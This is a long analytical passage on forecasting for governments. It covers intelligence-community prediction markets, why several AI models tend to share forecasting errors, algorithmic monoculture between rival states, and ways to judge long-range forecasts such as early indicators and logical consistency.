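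The scoring may have given the project a further small advantage. A question's score was the average over the days it was open. The first day's forecast therefore determines the whole score if the event happens that day, but only a hundredth of it if the question runs for 100 days. This rewards forecasters for slightly overstating the chance that something will happen soon. The project's participants competed under this rule, while traders in the analysts' market did not.

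The traders could also bet outside their own fields, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have bet on the rouble. The study therefore doesn't show how specialists would have done on their own subjects, or how a poll of analysts would have done with the project's algorithm. It does show that members of the public could match analysts with access to secret information when both groups used a market. This is surprising, and it is consistent with the strong performance of AI forecasters that read only public sources. But the answers to these questions would appear in the news, and secret information may be more useful for other kinds of questions.

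### The classified market against intelligence reports

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, proposed the Policy Analysis Market, a prediction market on political events in the Middle East. The plan was so controversial that it was cancelled a day after its announcement. When the intelligence agencies opened their own market in 2010, they put it on a classified network and had people trade in points instead of money, to avoid conflicts of interest. By one estimate, the market received 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

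*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared this market's forecasts with those in the agencies' normal reports. The researchers drew 99 questions from 41 well-regarded reports and posted them on the market. Intelligence reports seldom give numbers, and a typical passage might express "moderate confidence" that a country faces more risk of violence. Five experienced analysts therefore read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied.

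The market's forecasts missed the outcome by 0.302 on average, while the reports, as these readers understood them, missed by 0.416. The market had newer information because its questions opened weeks or months after the reports. But when the readers adjusted their estimates for current events, the reports' error fell only to 0.394, which closed about a fifth of the gap. The market's lead was also smaller on the questions that opened longest after the reports.

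Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argued that the study had really compared the market with five readers. Each reader gave a personal forecast, estimated what the report implied, and then updated their own forecast. Mandel calculated Brier scores for all of them.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
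| What readers thought the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for current events | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecast after reading the report | 0.150 |

Before reading the report, readers working alone were about as accurate as the market, and afterwards they were perhaps slightly better (p = 0.087). Mandel also found a correlation of 0.52 between what readers believed and what they thought the reports implied, which suggests that their own views influenced how they interpreted the reports. Even if the market was more accurate, its method might not be the reason, because traders chose which questions to answer and when, while analysts write on assigned subjects to a deadline.

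In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that the two sets of estimates would be correlated anyway, because both concerned the same events. Someone who forecasts Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather website's forecast will produce two similar lists without any bias. To separate this effect from bias, Lehner and Stastny compared each reader's beliefs with other readers' interpretations of the reports. On average, readers' beliefs had a correlation of 0.43 with their own interpretations and 0.26 with other readers' interpretations. The difference between the squares of these figures is about 0.12, so personal bias accounts for roughly 12% of the variation.

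This answers the charge that the readers substituted their own views, but not the objection about self-selected traders. Mandel's proposed remedy, giving the same questions to analysts working in the usual way and to the market, would settle much more. Lehner and Stastny have a stronger argument when they say that they measured the reports as readers understood them, since a minister also acts on what a report seems to mean. Readers' interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people read. Two readers who took the same report to mean 20% and 70% could give a minister opposite advice.

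All the scores were poor, which neither side dwells on. The study's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who had known this rate and answered 18% every time would have scored about 0.15, which is better than the market and as good as the readers' best forecasts. Nobody could have known the exact rate beforehand, but a forecaster who started from the fact that feared events seldom happen would have scored much better. Of 15 events to which the market gave roughly a 70% chance, only four happened. Extremizing those forecasts to 85% would have made them worse, although extremizing would have improved the market's forecasts near 30%, where four of 35 events happened.

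### Why the forecasts seldom reached decisions

The market lost its funding in 2020 even though its forecasts were good. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community, had taken it over and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that a research agency should not run a permanent service. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports had cited the market in its lifetime. None of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of a report that had used a prediction poll.

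Other programmes have lasted longer. Britain's intelligence community runs Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament modelled on the American ones, which Martin lists among the platforms that governments use on a continuing basis. According to Arc Digital, the tournament's ranking rewards confidence in correct forecasts and penalises it in wrong ones. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, studied the case of a State Department bureau working on narcotics and law enforcement that also tried Good Judgment's tournaments. However, a platform can run for years even if ministers ignore its forecasts.

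Samotin and colleagues asked 25 current and former officials how future forecasting programmes could become permanent, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of interviews, decision-makers' lack of interest in 56%, and ignorance of the tools' accuracy in 48%. Difficulty of use and lack of transparency each came up in only 8%. The answers are opinions about causes, and most of the officials already knew the forecasting programmes, but few outsiders could have observed as much.

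Much of the lack of interest came from the choice of questions. One official complained that the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Stastny and Lehner's method shows how this happens. To make a worry about widespread violence scorable, they ask whether two groups will fight a battle that kills at least 100 people within a week, with at least ten dead on each side. A minister who cares about the country's stability may have no use for that number. Another official went too far in saying that few major decisions depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. An evacuation that costs a third as much as the loss it would prevent is worth ordering at 40% but not at 20%. But the forecast has to be about the event that would trigger the evacuation.

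AI forecasters remove part of this obstacle, because an official no longer has to wait for a tournament to adopt a question and can ask 20 versions of it in an afternoon. But each version still needs a clearly defined outcome, and the official has to work out which outcomes matter to the decision. If the decision depends on what effects a policy would have, even a well-written question about what will happen may not help.

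Markets and polls also gave numbers without reasons. Few officials blamed this for the programmes' failure, but when Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a forecast, most wanted to know how the forecasters had reached it. Stastny and Lehner's study supports that preference, because the analysis in the reports helped readers even where the forecast was misleading. In 32 of the 37 cases in which a reader moved away from a report's apparent forecast after reading it, the reader became more accurate. AI forecasters do give reasons, but if the number is the median of several runs, no single run's explanation fully accounts for it.

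Intelligence agencies were reluctant to have their forecasts scored before either technology existed. Friedman and Zeckhauser write in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US intelligence does not systematically check the accuracy of its estimates, and that many officials and scholars defend this by calling such checks impossible or unwise. One of Samotin's interviewees thought that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. AI does not remove this fear and could make it worse, because a machine forecast can easily be produced for every question and will always be there for comparison. An analyst who overrules the machine and turns out to be wrong is easy to identify.

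AI has the powerful sponsors that the prediction market lacked. Officials told Samotin and colleagues that a programme needs a senior "champion" who controls money, and the CIA's director and deputy director now promote AI in public. Sponsorship can get forecasts into reports, but someone still has to take responsibility for the system, keep its record and explain its limits. Of the interviewees, 60% also wanted to require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, while others expected analysts to follow such a rule only as a formality.

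More numbers in reports would also risk misleading readers. Analysts told Lehner and Stastny that they avoid percentages partly because readers assume a number comes from a formal statistical analysis. Readers would be even more likely to make this mistake with a percentage from a computer.

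## Why several AI models can be wrong together

A cautious official might ask three AI models for the chance of an invasion instead of relying on one. An estimate of about 70% from all three is less reliable than it looks if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Good evidence indicates that they often do, although the most striking measurement of this proves less than it seems to.

### How correlation limits averaging

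Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with variance σ². If the errors are independent, overestimates partly cancel underestimates, and the average forecast has an error variance of σ²/n. If instead every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation r, the variance of the average adds up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², all divided by n². This comes to

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

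A group of m independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many independent forecasters would bring the same benefit from averaging:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Averaging three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces error only as much as averaging 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent models cannot exceed 1/0.77, or about 1.3. By the same formula, a hundred people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 4.8 independent people. The formula covers only the part of the error that varies from question to question. If every model overstates every risk by ten percentage points, the average does too, however many models there are.

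The identity for averaging several runs of one model holds for any group of forecasts of a single event. If p̄ is the average of the forecasts pᵢ and y is the outcome (0 or 1), then

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The last term measures how much the models disagree. Suppose three models give an event probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%, and it doesn't happen. Their average squared error is 0.497 and their disagreement is 0.007, so the squared error of their average forecast is 0.497 − 0.007 = 0.49. Averaging barely reduced the error because all three models were wrong in the same direction.

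More disagreement reduces a group's error only if the members' average error rises by less than their disagreement does. If the models had said 40%, 70% and 100%, their disagreement would have risen to 0.06, but their average error would have risen to 0.55, and the group's error would still have been 0.49. For this reason, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) warns against reading the identity as a causal law.

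### Three models on 568 questions

The correlation of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models received some background on each question but could not search. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and found that the errors of the three pairs of models had correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but the average correlation was still 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty.

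Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise" and puts their effective number at about 1.3. But 1.3 is the limit for an unlimited number of such models, and the figure for three is 1.2. Spiro also cites earlier research that typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of people in a crowd, which makes the models look three to five times more alike than people. However, Spiro did not measure the correlation between people on these 568 questions, and the method almost guarantees a high correlation.

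In the study, a forecaster's error on a question is its forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question are both 0.5 too low when an event happens and 0.5 too high when it doesn't. Their errors correlate perfectly, even though neither has a mistaken belief about any particular event.

The same thing happens to well-informed forecasters with separate evidence. Suppose half the events in a set happen, and two forecasters each have their own clue about every event, which is right 70% of the time. Each forecasts a 70% or 30% chance, depending on the clue, and both are perfectly calibrated. Their forecasts are on average 0.42 too low for events that happen and 0.42 too high for those that don't. The covariance of their errors is therefore 0.42², or 0.176, and each has an error variance of 0.21, so the correlation between their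 errors is 0.84. This is higher than Spiro's figure, even though these forecasters share no evidence.

More generally, take two calibrated forecasters with the same Brier score whose clues are related only through the outcome. If a share q of the events happen, the correlation of their errors is

r = Brier score / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is never more than 0.25. Spiro's models had an average Brier score of 0.175, so forecasters this accurate would have a correlation of at least 0.70 even with no shared bias. This benchmark is rough because the models were not well calibrated, overestimating the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Still, most of the 0.77 correlation could come from the shared outcomes alone. The effective number still correctly indicates how little plain averaging improves the Brier score, but it does not show why the improvement is small.

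An official who receives two matching forecasts needs to know why they match. If two forecasters with separate clues both give 70%, the right combined forecast is 84%, but if two copies of one model both give 70%, it is still 70%. The correlation of errors is high in both cases, so the official can't use it to decide which combined forecast is right.

To isolate the bias that models share, researchers would need people and models to answer the same questions on the same day from the same material. They would then compare how strongly errors correlate between pairs of models and between pairs of equally accurate people, separately for events that happened and events that did not. Separating the outcomes removes the correlation created by subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts. In the example of the two clues, the correlation would fall to zero. The comparison with people accounts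 for evidence that misled everyone, so any extra correlation between the models would come from mistakes that models share and people do not.

Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had spread to human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Between the start of that month and February 2023, the community's forecasts moved slightly towards the forecasts the models would give. They also moved towards the actual outcomes, and after Spiro adjusted for this, the models had no detectable influence (p = 0.36). However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covered only ChatGPT's first months, when few forecasters can have relied on it, so it is weak evidence about AI's influence on officials in 2026.

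### Shared mistakes on exam questions

Two studies from 2025 found that models often give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined 71 models on about 14,000 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

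*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a stricter measure. Two independent models that each get 90% of questions right will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them. Goel and colleagues therefore counted only the overlap beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. They compared each of 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this also holds for forecasting, governments will find it harder to get an independent second opinion as models improve.

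But random guessing is a weak baseline, because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong options are tempting. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) repeated both analyses with a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty. The excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Low excess correlation does not mean the models are independent, because the analysis estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model makes the same error, the analysis classifies the question as hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation among them, but it appeared as they added models from other companies. In a larger and more varied collection of mostly open models, they found that models clustered by developer rather than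 by the subjects they were good at. Their results support including people in any test of shared bias, because a test that includes only similar models can miss it.

### When a different model helps

Running one model many times is the least effective way to build a group of forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small open models to estimate 529 quantities that are hard to look up. Combining 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Errors in answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which made 30 answers equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.59, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.7. Because the models estimated quantities rather than yes-or-no events, chance in the outcomes can't explain the correlation.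 Part of it came from models overestimating small numbers and underestimating large ones, but different models still tended to err on the same questions after the researchers removed that trend.

The forecasting company Mantic tested which models are worth combining (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*). It used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open OpenAI model that Mantic had trained further on forecasting. Mantic gave the models research gathered in advance and tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among them, with at most three from any one model.

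The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best combination without it. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, the score fell by about 1.7 points without Grok, 0.6 without the specially trained model, and less than 0.1 without GPT-5 or without Gemini. Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it added the most because its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5's and Gemini's forecasts were similar enough that either model could replace the other.

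This is better evidence about similarity than Spiro's correlations, because the researchers compared the forecasts directly, without subtracting a common outcome. But they chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they gave no confidence intervals. The ranking is plausible, but a gap of 1.7 points might not appear on new questions.

Douven's study supports this conclusion. Douven trained a simple statistical model to weight the forecasts of 15 AI models. Models whose errors were more independent tended to get more weight (a correlation of 0.48), but accuracy had almost no relationship with weight (−0.08). With only 15 models, the first correlation falls just short of statistical significance. On questions that resolved after the AI models' training ended, the weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.241 (lower is better), compared with 0.313 for the plain average.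 Weighting therefore helped, but the result was barely better than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

A model that differs from the others must also forecast well to improve the combined forecast. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a tournament on start-up companies, combining all 20 models gave worse results than using the best model alone. Only a pair of strong models did better than the best one, and not by a significant margin. Metaculus's team of all 274 bots likewise did far worse than its ten best.

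### Where shared errors come from

One likely cause is that developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so the models learn the same popular narratives and have the same gaps. Spiro found signs that they also learn people's habits of judgement. Before ChatGPT, both the Metaculus community and the models overestimated the chance of technological events by about 25 percentage points and of geopolitical events by about 7. This comparison is only suggestive, because it covers just five topics and again measures both groups largely against the same outcomes. If the pattern is real, a model is a poor check on an analyst, because it tends to repeat the errors the analyst was already likely to make.

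Models also read the same sources when they search. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, describe this with a simple formula. Let a share s of each forecaster's error come from shared material and the rest from private material, with equally large and independent errors in both. The correlation between two forecasters is then

s² / (s² + (1 − s)²).

The correlation between two models' errors is 0.5 when half of the error comes from shared material and 0.94 when 80% does. In one experiment, three copies of one model forecast 250 Polymarket questions. When the copies all read the same documents and discussed them, their disagreement fell by about three quarters and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. Giving each copy some documents of its own improved the Brier score from 0.182 to 0.165.

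The researchers credit the private documents, but in one of their own checks the score was also 0.165 when the copies all read everything and exchanged only arguments, not probabilities. On a second set of questions, however, private documents gave a significant further gain. Giving models private documents and having them exchange arguments without probabilities are both cheap, and an agency that runs several models could do both.

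Similar tuning may be a third cause. After the main training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate as helpful. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, especially among models with this extra training. They did not test whether the training caused this. If it gives every model the same cautious or confident style, they may all overstate or all understate risks, even when they draw on different information.

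Finally, AI forecasters often receive the same market price. If two models each base 80% of their forecast on the price, Li and colleagues' formula again gives a correlation of 0.94, and both are wrong whenever the market is. An agency can easily miss this because each forecast comes with its own rationale, even though the number came mostly from the market. The agency can check for it by rerunning the same models without the price.

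### Agreement that looks like confirmation

Suppose three ministries each consult a different AI model, and each tells the prime minister that the chance of an attack is 70%. A prime minister who started at 50% and treated the three reports as independent evidence would arrive at 93%. But if the models all drew the same inference from the same articles, the estimate should be only 70%. If a pre-emptive strike is justified only above 80%, counting the same evidence three times would lead the government to launch an unjustified one.

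Extremizing moves a pooled forecast further from 50% on the assumption that the forecasters have different evidence, but it can also help when they share evidence. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system that averages ten runs, applied the formula with a constant of 1.73 and improved the system's Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. The ten runs came from one system and presumably shared much of their evidence. Extremizing more likely helped because the system's forecasts were too close to 50%, as the report's data indicate. It also makes a forecast worse whenever the forecast starts on the wrong side of 50%.

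Other systems need the opposite correction. Li and colleagues found that their model overestimated how likely events were, so they moved its forecasts towards 30%. A forecast of 70% becomes 81% under the first system's rule and 50% under Li and colleagues' rule. Averaging the log-odds tends to give more extreme forecasts than a plain average, and in Douven's study it worsened the Brier score of ten commercial models from 0.312 to 0.360 on the questions that resolved after training. An agency therefore can't simply reuse a constant from a published system, and if its own system has no record on similar questions, the safer choice is not to extremize.

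Letting the models debate first can make the problem worse. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, three rounds of discussion removed 93% of the disagreement within a team but left the shared error almost unchanged. A minister who saw only the final forecasts might take their agreement as a sign of certainty.

The British decision-makers in Hughes and colleagues' study trusted an AI finding more when a non-AI source corroborated it. This is a good rule as long as the other source is independent. An allied service's assessment or a think tank's report may itself rely on a chatbot, in which case the minister is reading the same model's output twice. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends that evaluations of several agents report how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps. Governments could require the same information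 in any briefing that cites more than one forecast.

### The same forecast in two capitals

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when everyone uses the same algorithm for a certain type of decision. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that it is less harmful than critics suppose. The debate it addresses mostly concerns fields such as hiring and lending, where critics fear that one algorithm will reject the same person everywhere. The danger is different in an international crisis, because one government's mistake can make another's more harmful.

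Allies that consult the same AI model lose a check on their judgement. If one government underestimates the risk of an invasion, its ally is more likely to agree and so less likely to challenge the mistake. In the first days of the 2026 war in the Middle East, the leading models that Li, Li and Zhou tested tended to make the same mistake of expecting quick containment. Even allies that relied on different models from that group could all have prepared for too short a war.

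For rival governments, the effect depends on how a crisis escalates. Suppose each of two governments has a 20% chance of misjudging the crisis.

| | Independent errors | Same error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither government misjudges | 64% | 80% |
| Exactly one misjudges | 32% | 0% |
| Both misjudge | 4% | 20% |

Suppose two rival governments each rely on an AI model that has a 20% chance of being wrong, and that separate models err independently. If one government's mistake is enough to start a war, sharing a model reduces the risk of war from 36% to 20%. If war starts only when both are mistaken, because either could otherwise back down, sharing a model raises the risk from 4% to 20%. An example of the second case is a naval stand-off in which both sides wrongly believe that one more step is safe.

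The best argument for shared forecasts is that they could prevent wars that begin because each side expects to win. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. The first puts its chance of winning at 70%, so it will not accept less than 60 in a settlement. The second puts its own chance at 60% and will not accept less than 50. These demands total 110, so no division of the territory satisfies both. If both instead accept a forecast that gives the first country a 55% chance, their minimum demands fall to 45 and 35, which leaves 20 to bargain over. This works even if the forecast is inaccurate, as long as both governments believe it. An accurate forecast would also make either government less likely to misjudge the crisis.

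Rival governments are unlikely to rely on the same forecast. Each knows things about its own forces that it will not reveal, and each would discount a forecast from a model built in the other's country. But their forecasts could still contain the same errors, even if they came from different models. In Mantic's experiment, the forecasts of Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, were close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Both models worked from the same research, though, and Chinese and American agencies would presumably give their models different material. The two governments might then disagree about who would win a war, when a common forecast could have helped them reach a settlement. Yet both could still be misled by mistakes that their models learned in training.

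## Judging forecasts whose outcomes arrive late or never

When AI models make the same mistake about events that happen every month, people can see it in their scores within a year. Shared mistakes in strategic forecasts are seldom caught this way, because the outcomes are rare and arrive late. Researchers have devised several ways to judge forecasters without waiting for outcomes. These methods can expose a bad forecaster, but none can show that a particular long-range probability is right.

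### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose one AI forecaster puts the risk of war between two countries at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. The difference matters, because over 25 years a 1% annual risk adds up to 22% and a 3% annual risk to 53%. A year without war has a probability of 0.99 under the first forecast and 0.97 under the second, so each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. An official who starts with no preference between them reaches odds of ten to one after n quiet years, where

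(0.99/0.97)ⁿ = 10, so n = ln 10 / ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 113.

Even 113 years is optimistic, because if the 1% forecast is right, the chance of getting through them without a war is only 32%. A single war would favour the 3% forecast by three to one, cancelling the evidence from 54 quiet years. If the true risk is 1%, the evidence would take about 250 years on average, allowing for such wars, to favour the 1% forecast by ten to one.

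The wait is much shorter if the official can pool similar cases. Fifty pairs of countries with the same risk would together accumulate 113 quiet years in a little over two calendar years. But the pairs have to be independent as well as similar. If one great power's guarantee keeps the peace among thirty of them, their quiet years are mostly evidence about that guarantee, and peace could end in all thirty at once. For a nuclear war between great powers, there are hardly any similar cases to pool.

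### Does short-range skill last?

A government could instead rely on forecasters with good records on short-range questions and hope that their skill extends to long-range ones, but there is little evidence on whether it does. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that the statistics needed to check them may no longer exist.

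In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) studied a rare set of long-range forecasts that could be checked against outcomes. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely certain countries were to openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that certain borders would change. After the last of these periods ended in 2022, the researchers calculated Brier scores (lower is better).

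| Topic | Specialists | Generalists | Always giving the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 |

Both groups did better than someone who knew only how often such changes happened. The nuclear specialists clearly beat the generalists. When they gave a country a better than even chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Specialists on borders had no such advantage, and as forecasts looked further ahead, errors about borders grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb follows better-understood principles than the politics of secession.

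The study shows that some forecasts 25 years ahead can be useful, but its evidence is thin. It drew on four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and only three of the countries it covered (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status. The significance tests treated each country and period as a separate observation, even though North Korea's first test, in 2006, determined the answer for several of them. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of success. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, specialists' 25-year forecasts ranked countries that went nuclear above those that didn't about 97% of the time. The follow-up lists easy questions as one likely reason for this accuracy.

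The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war, and the results show how much a good record can depend on luck. Proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the others gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. But 25 years without nuclear use favours the specialists' forecast by only 0.89/0.82, or 1.09 to 1. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, nobody can know whether the true annual risk in that period was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for all 25 years.

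One recommendation is to use a logarithmic score for catastrophes, with a penalty of −ln(p) if an event with forecast probability p happens. A forecaster who gave 1% loses 4.6 and one who gave 10% loses 2.3, while their Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.81 are much closer. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster, but it can't show which forecaster is better before the disaster happens.

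In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about threats to humanity as far ahead as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but the institute found no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

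The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. A government that consulted only the most accurate participants would therefore have heard roughly the same estimates as one that consulted only the least accurate. Nobody yet knows whose estimates are right, so the finding does not prove that forecasting skill fades over longer periods. A real correlation could also be hard to detect with so few questions and participants of such similar ability. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

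AI forecasters have matched superforecasters only on questions that resolve within months. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere (2023) called superforecasters an "imperfect fit for long-term questions". The same doubt applies to AI forecasters, because their reputation also rests on short-term questions.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The tournament's largest errors were about AI. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress AI systems made on four tests, and specialists gave 24.6%. For one outcome, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and specialists gave 8.6%.

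If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But faster AI progress raises scores on every test, so the four surprises are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The specialists made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, Anthropic's model Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software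 checks mathematical proofs, certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

One event happening after a 5% forecast does not discredit the forecaster, since one in twenty such events should happen. It is still much stronger evidence than a quiet year. This single proof would have shifted the odds tenfold in favor of a rival who had given it 50%, as much as 113 quiet years would in the example of the two war forecasts. The repeated errors in one direction are more worrying, although some experts Alexander consulted doubt that forecasting AI poses a special problem.

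Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so the tournament is not evidence that forecasters are too cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

Most strategic questions are political, and politics may be harder still to forecast. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's well-known 2021 essay on what AI would be like in 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, then models that reason in notes to themselves, then agents. But he also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, neither of which happened as described. *AI 2027*, a later scenario he co-wrote, wrongly predicted that China would centralise its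 AI laboratories by mid-2026. Nobody can score these predictions properly, because they mostly lacked probabilities and Nardo chose the examples afterwards. Still, the pattern resembles the gap between forecasts about nuclear engineering and forecasts about borders in Tetlock's study.

### Early indicators

An agency that can't wait until 2040 can look for events in the next year or two that would make the distant outcome more or less likely. Suppose it puts the chance of a war by 2040 at 10% and chooses a large mobilisation by 2028 as an indicator. It expects such a mobilisation in 60% of the futures that lead to war and 30% of those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the chance of war rises to 18% if the mobilisation happens and falls to 6% if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method called conditional trees for finding such informative questions, and has tried it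 on risks from AI.

Indicators are more useful for updating a forecast than for identifying the better forecaster. Suppose the agency puts the chance of war at 10% and a rival puts it at 30%, but they agree on how mobilisation relates to war. The agency would then give mobilisation a 33% chance, and the rival would give it 39%. If mobilisation happened, it would multiply the odds in favour of the rival's forecast by only 39/33, or about 1.18. Even war itself would multiply them by only three. If both forecasters give an indicator the same probability, its outcome doesn't help show which of them to believe.

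Some evidence suggests that early results indicate how accurate later forecasts will be. In Tetlock's study, the nuclear specialists made the best five-year forecasts and lost accuracy most slowly afterwards. But this is only one group forecasting on one topic, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no link between near-term accuracy and long-term views.

The main weakness is that the link between the indicator and the outcome is an untested judgement. If mobilisations usually precede negotiations rather than wars, the agency could predict every mobilisation correctly and still become steadily more wrong about war. Governments also watch each other's indicators, and a rival that knows which troop movements raise an alarm can avoid them.

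Breaking a forecast into parts reveals disagreements that a single number hides. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. The first saw a 20% chance that the regime would survive and a 90% chance of a bomb if it did. The second reversed the two figures. An official who saw only "18%" from both would not have known that they disagreed. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so the first forecaster was right about the weapons and the second was right about the regime.

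### Logical consistency

Officials can spot some of an AI forecaster's errors immediately because its probabilities contradict each other. Suppose the forecaster gives a blockade a 30% chance, and war a 50% chance if the blockade happens. The chance of both must then be 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. If the forecaster gives 25% when an official asks about both together, its answers are incoherent, and someone betting against it at its own odds could guarantee a profit.

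| The bettor's trades, in cents | No blockade | Blockade, no war | Blockade and war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells "blockade and war" for 25 | +25 | +25 | −75 |
| Buys "war if there is a blockade" for 50, with a refund if there is none | 0 | −50 | +50 |
| Buys half a share of "blockade" for 15 | −15 | +35 | +35 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

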